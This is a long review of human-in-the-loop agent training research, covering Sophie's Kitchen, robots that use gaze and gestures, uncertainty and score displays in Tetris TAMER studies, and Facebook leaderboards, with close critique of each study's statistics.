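*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes a study in which nine industry practitioners tried EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output. The tool asks users to grade sample outputs, then chooses checks that agree with their grades. The practitioners needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading, which the paper calls *criteria drift*. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular outputs people had seen.

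A study of nine practitioners cannot show how common this drift is. But their grades were used to select checks, not to train the model that wrote the outputs, so the drift did not come from rewarding the model's progress or teaching it the next step.

People who write reward functions in code also revise them after watching an agent. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth and colleagues (2023) observed reinforcement learning experts adjusting a reward function by trial and error. The resulting functions tended to suit the learning algorithm the expert had tested them on and could work badly with another. The experts also tended to judge how good each step was on its own, although the algorithm maximizes the total reward over many steps. Dog trainers on Mechanical Turk made the same mistake when they created positive reward cycles.

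In this case, the experts changed the reward in response to the agent's behavior, but their goal stayed the same. They knew what they wanted the agent to do and were searching for numbers that would produce it. A changed reward is therefore weak evidence that a trainer's goal has changed. Similarly, the museum visitors taught Mario to run to the right and then to collect mushrooms, but we cannot tell from their key presses whether they wanted mushrooms from the start or had the idea while they watched him run.

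### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Researchers could test this by having trainers teach a beginner after a skilled agent. Suppose a trainer has begun to punish the skilled agent in Tetris for leaving a single hole. If they were rewarding progress or teaching in stages, they should go back to rewarding that placement when the beginner makes it, but if they have discovered that they dislike holes, they should punish the beginner too. Researchers could also ask trainers to rate a fixed set of recorded placements before and after the session. A change in the ratings would suggest that the trainer's idea of good play had shifted. Because ratings can drift for other reasons, a second group would need to rate the recordings twice without training an agent in between.

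Rewarding progress and teaching the next step are harder to separate, because both make a trainer lenient with beginners and strict with experts. The two lead to different feedback once an agent can no longer learn. A trainer who knows this has no next step to teach and should judge each action against the final goal. A trainer who rewards progress might still be pleased by a placement that was better than the agent's usual play. Repeating the dog-rating experiment with some participants who believe they are only judging a recording could test this. The Tetris critique experiment used that deception but did not test whether critics and teachers changed their standards differently.

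Someone who rewards progress and someone teaching the next step would also respond differently to an agent that improves without getting closer to its goal. Suppose a dog that used to trample the garden now walks back and forth on the path without getting any closer to the house. The first trainer would approve, at least at first, while the second would withhold reward until the dog moved on. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, 16 of the 39 people rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before the rest of the task. But they saw each dog only once, so we can't tell from their ratings whether they would later have required more than staying on the path.

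The evidence so far fits different explanations in different settings. In the dog-rating experiment, the researchers fixed the goal and explained it in advance, so discovery is unlikely to have caused the difference between groups. Trainers punished the unchanged dog, which is better explained by their wanting the next step than by their rewarding progress alone. In the EvalGen study, discovery is the only one of the three explanations that fits easily.

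## Does it help if the agent shows where it is looking and when it is unsure?

Trainers adjust their teaching to their beliefs about the learner, which come mostly from watching it act. To reveal more, some researchers have given agents *informative behavior*, meaning anything an agent displays about its own learning that is not part of the task, such as a glance at an object before picking it up, a shrug or a pause. Here, an agent is unsure when it predicts nearly the same reward for several actions and so has little basis for choosing among them.

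Much of this research goes back to Sophie's Kitchen, a computer game that Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal built at the MIT Media Laboratory in the mid-2000s to study how ordinary people train a robot.

### A simulated robot that learns to bake

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal describe the first version in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*. Sophie, a simulated robot, stands between a shelf, a table and an oven. It can turn left or right, pick up an object, put one down, or use the object it is holding on another. To bake a cake, it must put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, move the batter to a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, each with two to seven available actions. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a reward of −1 and send Sophie back to the start.

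The trainer drags the mouse up for a positive reward or down for a negative one, on a scale from −1 to 1. In the first study, people could also click on an object to show Sophie what the reward was about. The learning program treated these rewards like any others, because the researchers only wanted to see what people would try to communicate.

Sophie learns by *Q-learning*, a standard method that stores a value Q for each action in each state. After taking action *a* in state *s*, receiving reward *r* and arriving in state *s′*, the program makes this update:

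Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The learning rate α, which sets the size of each correction, was 0.3, and the discount factor γ was 0.75. If all values start at 0 and Sophie gets a reward of 1 for picking up the flour, the value of that action rises to 0.3. The next time Sophie turns toward the flour, the value of turning rises to 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.3, or about 0.07, even if the trainer does nothing. Praise for one step therefore spreads to the steps that lead to it, unlike in a myopic TAMER agent.

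### Steering, praise and a changing picture of the learner

Eighteen people trained Sophie for as long as they thought necessary and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could then bake alone. All but one succeeded, but they did not use reward the way Q-learning assumes.

Many people used reward to steer Sophie's next action. If they had been judging its last action, they should have directed their object-specific rewards at the object it had just used, but eight people did so less than half the time. The clearest sign was that 15 of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. Leaving it there is no part of baking a cake, so they were evidently trying to get Sophie to pick it up. A learner that treats such a reward as feedback on its last action credits the wrong action, because the reward comes before the behavior it is meant to encourage.

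People also praised more than they punished, with 69.8% of their rewards positive on average. Sophie's improvement doesn't fully explain this, since most people already favored praise in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggested that people were trying to motivate Sophie, or that they gave up on punishment because Sophie did not visibly react to it.

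Later versions of the game gave some support to both ideas. MacQuarrie (2012), summarizing Thomaz and Breazeal's 2008 journal article *Teachable Robots*, reports that praise and punishment evened out when people could direct a reward at the robot itself instead of at the general situation. In another version, Sophie responded to punishment by reversing its last action where possible, for example by putting down an object it had just picked up. People no longer felt that Sophie was ignoring their punishments, and Sophie learned faster.

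The bias toward praise affects what an agent should learn from a positive reward. If some praise is encouragement, an agent that treats it as a judgment of its actions will overrate whatever it was doing. Because Sophie also counts future reward, excess praise could in principle create the kind of rewarding loop that trapped the dogs in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

The third finding is that the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas feedback declined with Cobot, Tetris and *Super Mario Bros*. Thomaz and colleagues had expected people to tire. People gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action over the whole session, and by the third quarter many were giving about one. In interviews, they said they had come to realize that their feedback was helping even when Sophie did not respond at once. Some said that she improved in stages, which is a fair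 description of Q-learning, because the effect of a reward may not show until the agent starts again and returns to the same state.

Many people tried rewarding particular objects at first, then stopped because it "did not seem to be working". They were right, because the program did not use their choice of object.

The rise in feedback does not refute the earlier results, because it comes from a small group whose pay depended on the outcome. The data also leave out the last quarter of training, when satisfied trainers would be most likely to give less feedback. The rise does show that feedback can increase when trainers discover that it works, so the amount depends on more than how long they have been training.

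### What happened when Sophie looked before acting

Since people were using reward to point at objects, Thomaz and Breazeal gave them a separate way to point. People could right-click an object to send a guidance message. If the message arrived during a short wait before Sophie's next action, Sophie chose at random among the actions that involved that object. According to MacQuarrie, guidance meant Sophie needed 39% fewer actions to learn the task.

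Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), describes the next step, in which Sophie used its gaze to show which actions it was considering. Before each action, the program found the highest-valued action and any others whose values were within a fixed distance of it. Sophie turned toward the object involved in each action for one second. If the trainer sent guidance, Sophie followed it. If not, it picked an action at random, with higher-valued actions more likely. It then acted, paused briefly for a reward and updated its values.

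Suppose Sophie is facing the shelf and assigns nearly equal values to picking up the flour, the eggs and the bowl. It looks at each in turn, which takes three seconds. After more training, picking up the bowl may have a clearly higher value, so Sophie looks only at the bowl and acts after one second. The trainer can therefore see which options Sophie is considering, and the game speeds up as Sophie becomes more certain.

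More than 75 people played the online version of the game. Judging from its statistical test, the gaze comparison included 53 players in two groups. Both groups could give rewards and guidance, but only one saw Sophie look at the candidates. For the other group, Sophie waited the same length of time before every action.

Thomaz counted how much guidance people gave when Sophie had three or fewer candidate actions (low uncertainty) and when it had three or more (high uncertainty). Moments with exactly three candidates fall in both groups, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

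| Condition | Guidance at low uncertainty | Guidance at high uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance only | 85% | 36% |
| Guidance with gaze | 79% | 48% |

The gaze group gave less of its guidance when Sophie had few options and more when she had many. Moments with more than three candidates received 21% of the gaze group's guidance, compared with 15% in the other group, and moments with fewer than three received 52%, compared with 64%. These shares exclude moments with exactly three candidates, which the original analysis counted in both categories. Both original differences were significant in one-sided tests (p = 0.015 and p = 0.027), which check for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would put the second just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

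Sophie also waited longer when it had more candidates, which gave people more time to click at those moments, so the result does not show that people read its gaze as a sign of doubt. A third group, with the same variable pauses but no gaze, would have separated the effect of the gaze from that of the wait.

Thomaz measured the timing of guidance, but not whether gaze helped Sophie learn the recipe in fewer actions. Later papers disagree about whether it did. Li and colleagues write that gaze made guidance less redundant but did not further improve learning, while *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2019) says it sped learning up. The thesis results support only the claim about timing. If there was no further gain, it may be because guidance had already made learning much faster, and extra guidance when Sophie has only one good option does no harm beyond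 wasting a click.

The effect on reward is also unclear. Thomaz and colleagues predicted that people would give more rewards when Sophie seemed uncertain, but the gaze results concern guidance, which steers the next action rather than evaluating the last one.

### Gaze that helps people correct mistakes

Gaze can be useful even when it does not show doubt. Thomaz also tested gaze on Leonardo, a physical robot with more than 20 motors in its face. People taught Leonardo the names of three colored buttons by pointing and speaking, then told it to switch them all on. With half of the people, Leonardo looked where they pointed, followed their faces, and shrugged when it could not interpret their speech. With the others, it looked straight ahead unless it was about to press or point at a button, and it did not show confusion.

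The analysis covered 18 people, nine in each group. The expressive robot's users finished in 105 seconds on average, compared with 176 for the others, but this difference was not quite significant (p = 0.082). Among people who had at least two errors, the expressive robot's users averaged 112 seconds and the others 293 (p = 0.008). Among those who had at most one error, the plain robot's users were slightly faster, at 82 seconds compared with 90. The subgroups are very small, but the pattern makes sense because Leonardo's gaze was useful mainly for finding mistakes.

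In the videos, people who pointed at the blue button and saw Leonardo still looking at the red one often switched to teaching the name of the red button. This prevented an error that they might not otherwise have noticed until the robot pressed the wrong button several steps later. People had to check what the plain robot had learned by asking it to point at the buttons, which they did 6.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for the expressive robot.

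A smaller robot called Junior used gaze to ask for help. In *Learning about Objects with Human Teachers* (Thomaz and Cakmak), 14 people placed objects in front of Junior, which poked or grasped them to learn what would happen. Junior could not act if an object was off-center or out of range, and for half of the participants it then tilted its head up toward the person and back down.

Everyone in the gaze group noticed the movement, but nobody could say exactly what caused it. They still tended to move the object, which solved the problem. Without the gaze, people waited, unsure whether Junior was about to act, and two sessions stalled until the experimenter stepped in. The evidence that gaze made corrections faster is weaker. After subtracting their normal pace, people took an average of 11.69 seconds to correct a placement with gaze and 13.57 without it, a difference that was not significant.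 When the researchers removed one unusual participant from the gaze group, the group's average fell to 5.93 seconds and the difference became significant. That participant accounted for about a quarter of all the cases in the test, which treated repeated errors by the same person as independent.

### When people misread the signal

Junior's gesture worked because almost any response to it was useful. A gesture that needs a more specific response can confuse people and make them teach worse.

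In *Transparent Active Learning for Robots*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz tested this on Simon, a humanoid robot that learned to recognize pictures made from two paper cutouts, such as a "house" or a "snowman". The teacher placed one cutout above the other and told Simon whether the result was an example of the picture. Simon used *active learning*, in which the learner chooses examples for a teacher to judge. It kept all the definitions that best fit the examples so far and looked for a new example on which they disagreed. If some definitions of a house required a red roof and others did not, an example with a blue roof would help Simon choose between them.

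Simon could not speak, so it made the request by pointing at the cutout to replace, looking toward a group of cutouts with the right shape and size, and lighting up its ears in the right color. It also shrugged when its remaining definitions gave different answers to a test question. The researchers told people that Simon might try to communicate, but not what gestures to expect.

In a pilot study, seven people taught Simon with these gestures and two taught it without them. Five of the seven did not understand the requests. Some thought Simon was pointing at a shape that mattered, or that its red ears meant it was angry.

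| Group | People | Accuracy of what Simon learned | Teaching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understood the requests | 2 | 94% | 20 minutes |
| Saw no requests or shrugs | 2 | 80% | 25 minutes |
| Saw the requests but misread them | 5 | 71% | 32 minutes |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The researchers also had to wait until after the sessions to group people by whether they understood the gestures, so those who did may simply have been better teachers. The session logs and interviews still suggest how misreading a signal could harm teaching. People who saw no requests worked through the combinations systematically, while those who misread the requests seemed to assume that Simon was keeping track. About 30% of the examples from people who misread the requests taught Simon nothing new, compared with 16% for teachers who saw no requests.

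Huang and colleagues found a similar split with a PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, although its teachers gave demonstrations, not rewards. Seventeen students showed it how to sort objects into bins. When a student selected an object, the robot turned its head toward the bin it expected them to choose. Nine students realized that the gaze showed the robot's prediction. The rest thought it was watching where the object came from, or nodding. Only the nine who understood the gaze taught the robot better with it than without it. Everyone did the session without gaze first, so practice may have contributed, but the other students had the same practice and showed no such gain.

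### The cost to the teacher

Even a clear request can make the interaction worse for the person. The two people who understood Simon both wanted more control over the lesson. One followed every request and stopped keeping track of what Simon knew, then became "skeptical" when it stopped asking. He added examples of his own in case Simon had missed something, and 12% of everything he showed it was uninformative. The other thought Simon's requests were inefficient because they changed only one cutout at a time. He wanted to "disobey", but sometimes "gave in" out of "pity".

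The robot's behavior accidentally made one participant feel pity, which is a poor reason to give an example. Another felt bad when she learned that she had left Simon's questions unanswered. But the two people who taught Simon without the gestures were also dissatisfied, and wished that it could ask questions or that they could ask it what it did not understand.

Chao and colleagues conclude that a robot should switch between leading and following, though they had not yet worked out how. Another reason not to let the learner lead all the time is that, in Coroiu and colleagues' virtual-reality study, feedback that people volunteered was more accurate than feedback the system prompted. A glance leaves the teacher more choice than a request does, since the teacher can ignore a glance without refusing anything.

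### Slowing down when unsure

An agent can also show doubt through the speed of its actions. In *A Need for Speed*, Peng, MacGlashan and colleagues (2016) tested this with a virtual dog in a simulated house. People trained it with reward and punishment to follow commands such as "move the blue chair to the purple room". The dog learned with Loftin and colleagues' strategy-aware method, which can also treat silence as evidence about what the trainer wants.

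The program keeps a list of tasks the trainer might have in mind and updates the probability of each one from the feedback. To find the probability that an action is the best one, it adds up the probabilities of the tasks for which that action is best. It then measures doubt by the *entropy* of these probabilities, which is high when they are spread evenly and zero when one action is certainly best:

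H = −Σ p(a) ln p(a)

Here p(a) is the probability that action *a* is the best one. With two equally likely actions, H is about 0.69. If one has a probability of 98%, H is about 0.10.

H measures doubt about the next action, not about the task. Suppose the dog's program is unsure whether the trainer wants the yellow room or the blue room, but both lie through the same door. The choice of action is certain at every step to the door, so H is zero and the dog moves fast. It slows down only where the two routes separate, which is the first place a reward or punishment could distinguish the two tasks.

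Peng and colleagues designed three ways to turn entropy into speed. In the simplest, the time between steps is

T = T_fast + (T_slow − T_fast) × H

where T_fast and T_slow are the shortest and longest intervals the designer has in mind. If these were 0.5 and 2 seconds, the dog would wait about 1.5 seconds when torn between two equally likely actions, and about 0.65 seconds when 98% sure. The second method replaces this straight line with an S-shaped curve. The third uses only two speeds and slows down whenever H is above 0.1.

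In the main study, sixty people each trained dogs in three houses, then trained a new dog that behaved differently in the same houses. The researchers wanted trainers to finish quickly and in few steps, give more explicit feedback where it was needed, and end up with a dog that reliably learned the task. They report that people gave more explicit feedback where the dog was uncertain, and that the variable-speed dog outperformed fixed-speed dogs on several of these measures.

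People may have responded to the extra time without realizing the agent was unsure. In an earlier experiment with 30 trainers, reported in *Language and Policy Learning from Human-delivered Feedback*, Peng, Loftin and colleagues used dogs that moved at constant speeds, so their speed could not show uncertainty. People taught 78% of the tasks when the dog took small, fast steps and 91% when it took small, slow steps. When the steps were large, speed made little difference (91% for fast and 93% for slow).

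The PR2 study supports the same conclusion. The robot turned its head more slowly when it was less confident, but almost nobody noticed. In an online version of the task, people taught no better when a character varied its speed to show its confidence than when it always moved at the same speed. These teachers could learn something from a gesture's speed only if they interpreted it. When Peng and colleagues' dog slowed down, it also gave trainers longer to respond before its next step, which helps even if they don't know why it slowed down.

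### Why showing doubt can make feedback more useful

A trainer can give only so much feedback, and its value to the learner depends on when it arrives. Suppose an agent must choose between two actions and a reliable trainer tells it which is right. If the agent considered both equally likely to be right, the answer removes 0.69 nats of entropy. If it was already 98% sure, the answer removes only 0.10 nats on average, about a seventh as much. The agent can use gaze, gestures and slowing down to draw feedback to moments when it is unsure. Gaze also shows which objects the choice involves, so the trainer can direct guidance to the right place.

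Showing where the agent is looking or when it is unsure helps only if the trainer's response can change what the agent does. Huang and colleagues had 87 people teach virtual characters to sort objects into three bins. Objects on an inner ring belonged in the nearest bin, and those on an outer ring belonged in the bin of the same shape. Before each placement, the character could move toward the bin it predicted. When it began with a strong preference for the nearest bin, its wrong guesses led people to show more outer-ring objects, and it learned more. When it began with no preference, showing its guesses made no difference to what it learned.

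A third character could not represent shape at all, so no example could teach it the second rule. Seeing its uncertain guesses led people to give more examples of something it could not learn, and its final performance was worse. They did get a more accurate idea of what it had learned, which would help someone decide when to give up.

Encouraging trainers to give feedback where the agent is unsure can also fail if they start to care more about reducing its uncertainty than about good behavior. Li and colleagues suggest this happened when they added an uncertainty bar to Tetris.

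All the signals described here are designed influence. A programmer decided that Sophie would look at candidate objects, that Simon would shrug and that the dog would slow down. Sophie's Q-learning took future rewards into account, but it stored no value for looking, so praise could not teach her to look at more objects to get attention. The number of glances depended only on how many actions had similar values, so the glances kept reflecting the uncertainty they were meant to show.

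Simon comes closer to planned influence, because it selected each request for the information the teacher's answer would provide. But its designers fixed both the rule for selecting a request and the gesture that expressed it, and Simon did not learn how people responded. Thomaz and Cakmak suggest that Junior could go further and learn that an off-center object tends to become centered after Junior looks at a person, just as it learned what happens when it pokes a ball. A robot that then looked at people to get objects centered would be using a learned prediction of their behavior, which Junior did not do.

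## Does showing an agent's uncertainty or score lead people to train it better?

Sophie's glances and the virtual dog's pauses showed doubt through movement. A designer can instead put a number on the screen beside the agent. Li, Hung and colleagues tested two such numbers in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (2013). One group of people trained a Tetris agent while seeing a bar graph of its uncertainty, another saw a bar graph of its score, and a third saw no graph.

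Everyone trained the same kind of TAMER agent. It could not learn from the graph and did not change its play in response to it, unlike the agent that Knox, Stone and colleagues programmed to place pieces badly when its trainer gave less feedback. So if the agents in one group learned to play better than those in another, the difference had to come from the feedback they received.

### What the bars measured

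The *score bar* showed how many lines the agent had cleared in the current game, next to the totals from earlier games. The *uncertainty bar* showed, for each placement, how unfamiliar the current board was. Li and colleagues assumed that an agent is more certain about a board if it has already received feedback on similar ones. The program describes every board with 46 numbers, so it can calculate the distance between two boards by squaring the difference between each pair of numbers, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It finds the three boards closest to the current one among those that have received feedback, and combines their distances:

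U = 0.55d₁ + 0.30d₂ + 0.15d₃

d₁ is the distance to the nearest of the three boards, d₂ to the next and d₃ to the farthest. If the distances are 2, 4 and 6, the uncertainty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.30 × 4 + 0.15 × 6 = 3.2. When the trainer presses a key, the current board joins the list of boards with feedback, at a distance of 0 from itself. The three nearest distances become 0, 2 and 4, and the uncertainty falls to 0.30 × 2 + 0.15 × 4 = 1.2.

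The agent's uncertainty falls to 1.2 whether the trainer rewarded a good placement, punished it by mistake or pressed a key at random, because the formula depends only on which boards have received feedback.

This uncertainty differs from the kind Sophie and the dog showed, which depended on how hard it was to choose between actions. If a TAMER agent predicted a reward of +1.0 for one placement and +0.9 for another on a board that closely resembles three it has had feedback on, its uncertainty bar would be low even though the choice was close. On an unfamiliar board, the bar would be high even if one placement had a much higher predicted reward than the rest.

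Li and colleagues knew the measure was crude but chose it because they expected it to bring in as much feedback as possible and hoped it would direct that feedback to the boards where the agent needed it most. They labeled the vertical axis only "high" and "low" so that trainers would focus on changes rather than exact values. They predicted that either bar would make people train longer, give more feedback and end up with a better agent.

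Li and colleagues ran the experiment online with 70 people aged 19 to 63 from more than ten countries. They randomly assigned participants to the three groups and encouraged them to train as often as they liked for seven days. They excluded 19 people who either never started or trained more than one agent because they came back under the wrong identification number. That left 16 people with no bar, 19 with the uncertainty bar and 16 with the score bar.

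### More training and more feedback

Both bars led people to train more, but in different ways. The first three columns of numbers in this table show each group's average divided by the no-bar group's average.

| Group | Time spent training | Placements during training | Key presses | Final offline performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bar | 1 | 1 | 1 | 926.5 lines per game |
| Score bar | 2.2 | 5.7 | 1.7 | 1,241.8 lines per game |
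| Uncertainty bar | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 645.1 lines per game |

The exact multiples are uncertain because the journal and conference versions of the experiment word them differently. In the journal version, trainers with the uncertainty bar gave "3.9 times more feedback" than the control group. In the conference paper, they gave "390% more", which literally means 4.9 times as much. The other multiples have the same problem, though the direction of each difference is clear.

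People with the score bar gave about a third as many key presses per placement as the control group, while people with the uncertainty bar gave about 1.4 times as many. Trainers could also speed up the falling pieces, and in the score-bar group pieces landed at more than twice the control group's rate. That group seems to have spent much of its extra time watching the agent play, perhaps to see how high the score would go. These figures are rough because they are ratios of averages, which a few very persistent people could strongly affect. The longest training lasted about 20,000 placements.

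Most of the increases were statistically significant, but Li and colleagues used one-tailed tests, and two-tailed tests would double the p-values. The increase in key presses with the uncertainty bar (p = 0.016) would still be significant at the usual 0.05 level, as would the increases in time and placements with the score bar. The increases in key presses with the score bar (p = 0.034) and in time with the uncertainty bar (p = 0.05) would not. The increase in placements with the uncertainty bar (p = 0.076) was not significant even in the one-tailed test.

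Feedback still declined as training went on, as it had with Cobot and Mario, but the uncertainty bar slowed the decline considerably. Everyone in the control group had stopped training by about 2,800 placements, while some people with the uncertainty bar were still giving a good deal of feedback after 6,000.

Much of that late feedback may have had little effect, because the agents in all three groups made most of their gains in the first 400 placements and leveled off after 600.

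### Did the agents play better?

Agents trained with the score bar cleared 34% more lines than the control group's agents in the final test, and agents trained with the uncertainty bar cleared 30% fewer, but neither difference was statistically significant (p = 0.27 and p = 0.24, respectively). Li and colleagues acknowledge this in the results, but in the abstracts of both papers they state as a finding that performance improved only when trainers saw information about performance.

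The one-tailed test is a particular problem for the uncertainty bar because Li and colleagues predicted that the bar would produce better agents, and its agents did worse. A p-value of 0.24 can only come from testing for a difference in the opposite direction to their prediction. A two-tailed test would give about 0.48, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance nearly half the time if the bar had no effect.

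Scores varied far more between individual agents than between groups. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, was more than 1,100 lines when calculated from the p-values. Each gap between groups was less than a quarter of that. A study would need more than 200 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap that small, and this one had 16 to 19.

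Li and colleagues also note that the score-bar agents did better than the others throughout training, and the uncertainty-bar agents worse. This consistency adds less evidence than it seems to. The researchers tested policies saved every 200 placements, so successive tests measured the same few dozen agents. When someone stopped training, the researchers carried that agent's last score forward into all the later averages. A group with two or three unusually good agents would therefore stay ahead at nearly every point.

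The experiment is fairly good evidence that a display changes how much people train, but weak evidence that it changes how well the agent plays after training. It also counts against the assumption that more feedback makes a better agent, because the group that gave by far the most feedback showed no sign of an advantage.

### Where the feedback went

To find out why so much extra feedback had not helped, Li and colleagues looked at which boards received it. They used *principal component analysis*, which combines many measurements into a few that capture as much of the variation as possible. The main component, which accounted for 45% of the variation between boards, roughly measured the stack's height and number of holes. The second, which accounted for about 9%, measured the stack's outline, ranging from an "n" shape, high in the middle and low at the sides, to a "u" shape.

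The three groups gave feedback on similar boards for the first 300 placements. After that, people with the score bar mostly responded to fairly level stacks, while people with the uncertainty bar responded to a much wider range of shapes, including many n-shaped ones. In the conference paper, Li and colleagues suggest that feedback on n-shaped stacks does little to help the agent learn. Some people with the uncertainty bar kept their feedback concentrated on a narrower range of shapes, and they trained better agents.

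The formula may partly explain why feedback spread out. The bar is highest on boards unlike any that have received feedback, so a trainer who wants to lower it has to give feedback on unfamiliar boards. The designers intended this because they expected an agent to learn best from feedback on as many different boards as possible.

The Tetris agent uses the same learned weights on every board, so feedback on unusual boards could do harm. For example, careless feedback on a lopsided stack may also worsen the agent's play on level stacks.

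The evidence for this account is mostly visual. Li and colleagues plotted each board as a dot and drew the boards that received feedback on top of the rest. They report no statistical test of the difference, and people who press keys several times as often will cover more of the plot even if they choose boards in the same way as everyone else. A poor agent also builds more misshapen stacks for its trainer to respond to, so the unusual boards could be a result of weak play as well as a cause.

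### A simulated trainer who wants the bar to go down

The journal version adds a simulation of one way the uncertainty bar might distract people. Li and colleagues assume that trainers reward placements they think are good and punish those they think are bad. When they have no strong opinion, an ordinary trainer does nothing, but a distracted trainer sometimes presses a key to lower the bar, choosing reward or punishment at random. The probability of such a key press is written ε (epsilon).

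Li and colleagues began with the recorded feedback of the 16 people who had trained without a bar. For every placement that had received no feedback, the program added a random reward or punishment with probability ε. Suppose a trainer had responded to 40 of the first 100 placements. With ε at 0.25, the program would keep those 40 responses and add random ones to about 15 of the remaining 60. It then trained a new TAMER agent on the altered record. They repeated this ten times for each trainer and each value of ε from 0.1 to 0.5.

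As ε rose, average uncertainty and the trained agents' scores both fell, as in the real group. At ε = 0.25, both were very close to the figures for people with the uncertainty bar. Matching two results by adjusting one number is mildly encouraging.

The simulation does not match the real group's uncertainty throughout training. With ε at 0.25, it matches over the first 400 placements, but its uncertainty is much too high afterward. An ε of 0.5 fits the later period best, but it makes uncertainty too low at the start and matches the final score poorly. Li and colleagues conclude that people may have become more distracted once the agent stopped improving. With no further progress to aim for, they would have been more inclined to press keys just to lower the bar.

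That is plausible, but it means that no single value of ε describes the trainers. The model also cannot account for how long people with the uncertainty bar kept training, because its simulated trainers stopped when the control group's trainers had stopped. It treats every silence as a lack of opinion, but if a trainer was silent because they were satisfied, a random punishment would do more damage. The estimate of 25% therefore depends on why trainers in the control group were silent.

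Most importantly, the drop in performance that the simulation explains may have been due to chance. The simulation shows that random feedback on a quarter of the unanswered placements would be enough to cause a drop of that size, but it cannot show that anyone gave random feedback. Asking trainers why they had pressed a key, or checking whether they gave contradictory feedback on similar boards, would be a more direct test.

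One questionnaire result fits the idea of distraction. Li and colleagues asked participants about their empathy and competitiveness, and 38 replied. Among those who had seen the uncertainty bar, more empathetic people trained worse agents (r = −0.73, p = 0.004). Empathetic people might be more troubled by an agent that seems unsure and try harder to reassure it. However, the researchers calculated 24 correlations, each on a small group, and with that many, about one would normally look significant by chance. In the score-bar group, more empathetic people gave more feedback (r = 0.60, p = 0.024), which is harder to explain in the same way. Competitiveness had no significant relationship with anything they measured, even among people who saw the score.

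### "You get what you measure"

Li and colleagues connect their results to a saying from research on organizations, "you get what you measure". People who see a number tend to work on it and neglect goals it leaves out. For example, a software team that must report how many bugs it closes may close the easy ones first. By this account, people with the score bar worked on the score and people with the uncertainty bar worked on the uncertainty, at the expense of good play.

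The experiment's design gives some support to the idea that people try to improve whatever number they see. The two bars looked alike and sat in the same place, so they differed mainly in what they measured. The score also corresponds to what the researchers wanted, whereas the uncertainty measure can fall without the agent playing any better. If people do respond this way, a designer should show a number that is hard to improve except by teaching well.

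But each half of the claim has a weakness. The 315-line difference offered as evidence that showing the score raised it was not significant. The drop in uncertainty is less informative than it looks, because more feedback lowers this measure almost automatically. When another board gets feedback, the distances from any given board to the three nearest boards with feedback either shrink or stay the same. People who gave more feedback for some unrelated reason would therefore have lowered the uncertainty too.

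One such reason might be that the uncertainty bar dropped each time the trainer pressed a key, whereas the score bar moved only when the agent cleared a line. People may like to see their actions have an effect. Sophie's trainers also gave more feedback once they realized that it was helping. A bar that only counted the trainer's key presses would help test whether this is the reason. If people responded to it as enthusiastically, the cause would be the visible response rather than a wish to make the agent more certain.

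Li and colleagues say the principle needs more investigation before anyone can judge how widely it applies. They also conclude, more narrowly, that asking for more feedback helps only if trainers don't feel obliged to respond when they have no real opinion.

### Ranking trainers against one another

The score bar let people compare their agent only with its own past. In *Leveraging Social Networks to Motivate Humans to Train Agents*, Li, Hung and colleagues (2014) then tested whether people would train better if they could compare their agent with other people's. They put the Tetris agent into a Facebook app, which 85 people used, and created four conditions. One group saw no performance information, and another saw their own agent's past and current performance. A third group also saw a leaderboard that compared their agent with those of their Facebook friends and of everyone else using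 the app. A fourth had the leaderboard and received Facebook notifications about their ranking when away from the app.

People with a leaderboard trained for more placements and gave feedback on more of them than people without one. Adding notifications raised the average amount of training further, but the median was lower than with the leaderboard alone. The extra training evidently came from a few people who trained a great deal, while the typical person did not respond to the reminders. The number of notifications people received was barely correlated with how long they trained (r = 0.18, p = 0.39) and moderately correlated with how many placements they gave feedback on (r = 0.41, p = 0.04).

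The agents in both leaderboard groups also cleared more lines than the others in offline tests. Li and colleagues plot the averages but give no significance test for this difference, so it is unclear how much of it could be due to chance.

They also looked for a link between using the leaderboard and training well. The app recorded how often people moved the mouse over the leaderboard's tabs, which more than half of the people in the leaderboard groups did at least once. Those who did it more often trained for longer, with a correlation of 0.60 in the group without notifications and 0.89 in the group with them. They also ended up with better agents (0.72 and 0.67). These strong correlations may not mean that the leaderboard motivated people. Someone who trains for longer has more opportunities to look at it, and someone whose agent is doing well has more reason to check its rank. Comparing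 the groups gives better evidence of an effect than comparing people within them.

The museum study with Mario supports the idea that showing trainers a ranking helps more than showing them only a score. Li and colleagues showed even the control group their own agent's past and present scores, so the improvement in learning came from the leaderboard. But the museum visitors competed with people in the same room, while the Facebook users trained separately.

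Notifications led to more training but not to agents that cleared more lines, and the researchers' explanation for this changed as they analyzed the experiment further. *Learning from Human Reward Benefits from Socio-competitive Feedback* (2014), a longer conference paper, suggests that some trainers may have taught a more complex way of playing that suited a different measure of success. The experimenters counted lines cleared, but many versions of Tetris give extra points for clearing several lines at once. A player who wants those points will build up the stack and wait for the right piece, at the risk of ending the game early. An agent trained to play this way could clear fewer lines while doing exactly what its trainer wanted.

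In *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward*, Li, Whiteson and colleagues (2017) describe a leaderboard that showed both the agents' performance and their scores. They tested the agents under a scoring system that trainers might have been trying to maximize. Under this system, people who responded to the leaderboard and the notifications had trained better agents, and the notifications kept people training toward policies that scored higher. The researchers now concluded that notifications did improve learning.

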